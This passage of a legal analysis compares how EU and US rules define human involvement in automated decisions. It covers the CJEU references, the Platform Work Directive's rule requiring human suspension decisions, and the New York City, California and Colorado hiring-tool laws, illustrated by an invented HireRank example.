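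The third reference, C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers. A court-appointed expert had used software that was not intended for the EU market, adapted it to European standards, and checked its results against his own knowledge. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) says the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asked whether the software is a high-risk system and how fully the expert has to explain its calculations. It also asked whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply.

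Annex III covers AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* considers an expert's software to fall outside a literal reading of these words, but suggests borrowing the SCHUFA test. The question would then be whether the judge draws strongly on a result that neither she nor the expert produced.

The comparison shows a real danger, because judges often lack the knowledge to challenge an expert. But the parties are in a better position than OQ was, because they can question the expert in court, ask for a second opinion and appeal if the judge ignores their objections. The AI Act also classifies software by the purpose for which its provider designed it, and a judge's reliance on a report cannot easily change that purpose.

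Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, treated C-806/24 and C-245/25 as undecided in late May and thought neither could yet succeed under Article 86. EU Law Radar still listed C-245/25 as pending in August. The CJEU could dispose of both cases without interpreting Article 86, either because it did not apply at the relevant time or because the answers would not help decide the disputes.

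### Platforms may no longer leave suspensions to software

The Platform Work Directive addresses many of the problems that riders and drivers had raised under the GDPR. It covers software that takes *or supports* decisions that significantly affect people working through a platform. Its examples include decisions about access to assignments, earnings, the pricing of individual jobs, and the restriction, suspension or termination of accounts. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed people as well as employees, so drivers do not have to prove that they are employees to be covered.

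These examples would have strengthened the Amsterdam drivers' case in 2021, when the district court doubted that ride matching affected them significantly. A platform could still cite that judgment to argue that one missed ride is trivial. Its drivers could answer with the Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling and with the directive, which lists access to work as a typical significant effect.

Under Article 7 of the directive, a platform may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect personal data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Nor may it use personal data to predict whether she will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union, or to infer her ethnic origin or health. The Italian authority had to rely on several general GDPR principles to act against Foodinho, which had tracked riders after working hours,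 whereas an authority applying the directive could rely on an express prohibition. The directive also bans identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with other people's in a database, but a platform may still be able to check a driver's face against her own photograph.

A platform must tell its workers which systems it uses, the main parameters behind its automated decisions and how much those parameters count. It must do so by their first working day and before changes that affect them. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how these systems affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives taking part.

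The strictest rule, in Article 10(5), is that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule has no exception for contractual necessity or consent, which a platform could rely on under Article 22. Uber's automatic suspensions for suspected fraud would have breached it even if they lasted only an hour, so it would matter much less whether a short block is significant.

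The rule need not be expensive. Foodinho imposed 53,861 blocks in 2022. Had an employee spent five minutes on each before it took effect, that would have taken about 4,500 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. Having an employee available at night, when a passenger may report an assault, is harder. Like Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the directive allows the platform to suspend the driver at once, but it requires an employee to make that decision.

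The obvious next dispute is whether an employee who confirms every alert has "taken" a decision. Drivers can cite the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling on Uber's deactivations, and a platform could cite the district court's earlier ruling for Uber. The appeal ruling should carry more weight, because it concerned the same kind of decision and because the directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the competence, training and authority to override them. An employee who risks her job by clearing too many suspected drivers has little such authority, and the directive also requires platforms to protect overseers from dismissal for overriding the system.

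Article 11 covers workers' rights after a decision has been made. A worker may ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. If the platform restricts her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and adequately supported written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

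GDPR rulings should transfer more easily to the directive than to the AI Act because the same data protection authorities will enforce much of the directive. They are responsible for the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11, and the GDPR's higher limit on fines applies. But unlike the GDPR, the directive covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so the British drivers who used the GDPR against Uber in Amsterdam cannot use the directive for rides in London or Birmingham.

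Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the date, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she may be able to claim damages from the state. Until her country passes its law, she can still rely on Article 22, but the court would have to decide whether her suspension was "solely" automated.

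## California, Colorado and New York City: how much influence counts as deciding

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. States and cities have written their own rules, which differ on how much a tool must influence a decision to be covered. New York City's rules usually cover a hiring tool only if it counts for more than any other factor. California's rules apply only if no person is properly involved in the decision. Colorado's threshold is much lower, but no company has had to comply with its rules yet.

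### New York City's heaviest factor

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion, as Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring* explains. An employer that uses such a tool must tell candidates about it, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no further duty if the audit finds a disparity.

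The phrase "substantially assist" in New York City's law could have covered most software that scores job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase in its implementing rules. Under those rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

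The weight test depends too much on how an employer describes its procedure. If a score counts for 40% and an interview for 60%, the law does not apply, because the interview weighs more. If the employer records the interview as three criteria (experience, communication and motivation) worth 20% each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the law applies, even though the hiring has not changed. An employer that assigns no formal weights can say that the recruiter's impression mattered most.

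For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the audits and notices that 391 employers should have posted if the law covered them. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool did not carry enough weight for the law to apply. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. At that ratio, a tool selects each group at least four fifths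 as often as the group it selects most. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas DCWP had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. DCWP had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

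A regulator that relies on what employers publish faces much the same problem as the students did. Italy's data protection authority avoided it by sending inspectors to Foodinho. DCWP has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but better handling of complaints will help only applicants who know or suspect that software scored them.

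### California moves from helping to replacing

The California Privacy Protection Agency began with a much wider definition than it adopted. Its first draft, in November 2023, covered technology that made decisions or helped people make them. The version it formally proposed a year later required the technology at least to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor. A score that a recruiter treated as her main reason would have met this test even if she had read every application. The threshold was close to the one in the SCHUFA ruling, which is met when a lender draws strongly on a score.

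The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the agency had exceeded its powers and argued that people's right to opt out should cover only decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged caution, according to the National Law Review. In May 2025 the agency dropped the word "facilitate" from the draft, and its board adopted the revised rules in July with few changes, as the IAPP reported.

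The final rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" sounds as if it might include a tool that does most of the work while a person does the rest. The rules define it more narrowly. A business must use the output to make a decision "without human involvement", and Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the conditions for such involvement. The reviewer has to

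- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who approves a ranking without reading anything else fails the second condition, so an employer cannot avoid the rules with the kind of token review that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected. But the conditions do not limit how much weight she may give the score, so the rules do not apply if she studies each file and agrees with the software 98 times out of 100. California began with a rule close to the SCHUFA test and ended with one close to the European regulators' 2018 reading of "solely".

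The rules cover a broader range of technology. They can apply to simple rule-based credit scoring, and even to a spreadsheet if it replaces a human decision, according to another National Law Review article. An earlier draft of the rules gave the example of using a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote. This is sensible, because an employee who is denied a promotion by a formula is harmed just as much when the formula is simple.

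Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They must notify people beforehand and, on request, explain how the technology produced its output and how they used that output. They must also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. However, an employer need not offer job applicants either option if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. That exception could cover much hiring software, and a rejected applicant who sees only her own result will find it hard to show that a tool discriminates.

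### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on access to services and opportunities such as jobs, loans and housing, or on their cost or terms. That wording closely follows Article 22. To count as a substantial factor, an AI system's output only had to assist in making the decision and be *capable* of altering the outcome. Companies would have had to run risk management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments, according to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026).

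None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in court. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, so neither version is in operation as of early December 2026.

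The new law keeps the term "consequential decision" but replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence". Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The new definition excludes a score that could have changed the result but did not, which would have met the 2024 test.

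For borrowers, the new law settles a point that the GDPR left open. Zweifel-Keegan explains that an "adverse outcome" includes materially less favourable terms, so an applicant who gets a loan at a much higher interest rate can ask for an explanation.

"De minimis" ordinarily means too small to matter, and in August the Department of Law offered two readings of it. Under the first, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it was de minimis if it was not a *substantial* factor, which might be so when independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The department chose the second for its October draft, bringing back "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just removed, with a stricter meaning. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, noted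 the choice with approval on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Consumer advocates could object that it narrows the law, because a score that accounts for a fifth of a decision is hardly trifling.

The department offset this in the October draft by presuming material influence if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, and the finding about German banks in the SCHUFA case had the same weakness. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how its recruiter worked.

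The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. The adopted text, as quoted by Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, appears to have dropped the condition about consistency, which widens the presumption. An employer that reviews a score before or during its decision is presumed to have let the score influence that decision. The employer can now cite hiring someone the tool ranked low as evidence in its defence.

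To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who made the decision independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, unlike a manager who just hires the top name on the list. California's test does not mention time, although a recruiter who is otherwise qualified to review files carefully may have only one afternoon for 200 of them.

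When the law does apply, a rejected candidate must receive, within 30 days, a disclosure that explains the tool's role. If she asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist".

### One invented hiring tool

In an invented example, a large clothing chain is hiring store managers in New York City, Los Angeles and Denver. Its software, HireRank, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The table shows which rules apply depending on how the recruiter uses that score.

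| How the chain uses the score | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 60, and nobody opens their applications | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The recruiter hires the top-ranked person without checking anything else | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| She also interviews people and reads their CVs. The score counts for 40%, the interview for 35% and the CV for 25% | Applies, because the score weighs most | Does not apply if she understands the score and can depart from the result | Presumed to apply, and hard to rebut |
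| The same, but the score counts for 30%, the interview for 40% and the CV for 30% | Probably does not apply | Does not apply, on the same conditions | Presumed to apply, but easier to rebut |

A score can decide who gets the job even with the weights in the last row. Ana scores 90 on HireRank, 70 in the interview and 70 for her CV. Ben scores 40, 80 and 75.

Ana: 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 70 = 76

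Ben: 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 75 = 66.5

The recruiter rated Ben higher on both parts she assessed, but Ana gets the job. Scores that vary widely between applicants can affect the result more than interview marks that are fairly similar, whatever the formal weights.

In New York, Ben's best argument would be that the software overruled the recruiter's own conclusions. The chain would reply that it only added up three criteria and gave the interview the most weight. In California, he would have to show that the recruiter did not really analyse the files or lacked the authority to choose him. His position is strongest in Colorado, because the score plainly changed the outcome. Under the department's August draft, the chain could also use evidence that the other information supported its decision to rebut the presumption, but here that information supported Ben.

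Colorado's test therefore comes closest to what Ben would want to know, which is whether he would have been hired without the score. It also burdens employers the most, because they will need records of careful reviews even where the score made no difference. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

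The first row might be different under Crenshaw's proposal that Colorado exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as cut-offs. He argued that these tools exercise no discretion. The exclusion makes sense for a rule that drivers must hold a licence, but less sense for HireRank, where a person chose the number 60 and software decided who fell below it. In Italy, Foodinho made a similar argument about its parameters and lost.

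### Who could bring a case

European courts interpreted Article 22 largely because individuals such as OQ, CK and the Uber drivers could start proceedings. None of the three American rules gives a rejected applicant an express right to sue over a breach.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the total can grow, but a company facing a small penalty will usually find it cheaper to pay than to litigate the meaning of "substantially assist". California's privacy agency and attorney general can both enforce the state's rules, but individuals can sue under its privacy act only over certain data breaches.

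Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's law, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation first, so many disputes will end before they reach a judge. A court order in xAI's case has also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, Staney reports. The judge may decide whether Colorado can enforce the law but not address how much influence is material.

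Discrimination suits may produce an answer sooner. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains how Colorado's new law divides liability in such suits under state law. The developer and the employer are each liable for their share of the fault, but the developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended and it materially influenced the decision. A developer would therefore have good reason to argue that its score's influence was de minimis. A court could first interpret that phrase in a private lawsuit, even though nobody can sue under the new law itself.

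In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal discrimination case in California, Derek Mobley sued a company whose software employers use to screen applicants, rather than the employers that had rejected him. In July 2024 the judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Like Workday, SCHUFA had argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU looked at how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's score, whereas Mobley's theory depends on whether employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. In August, Colorado's Department of Law raised a related question when it asked who should inform candidates if a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result.
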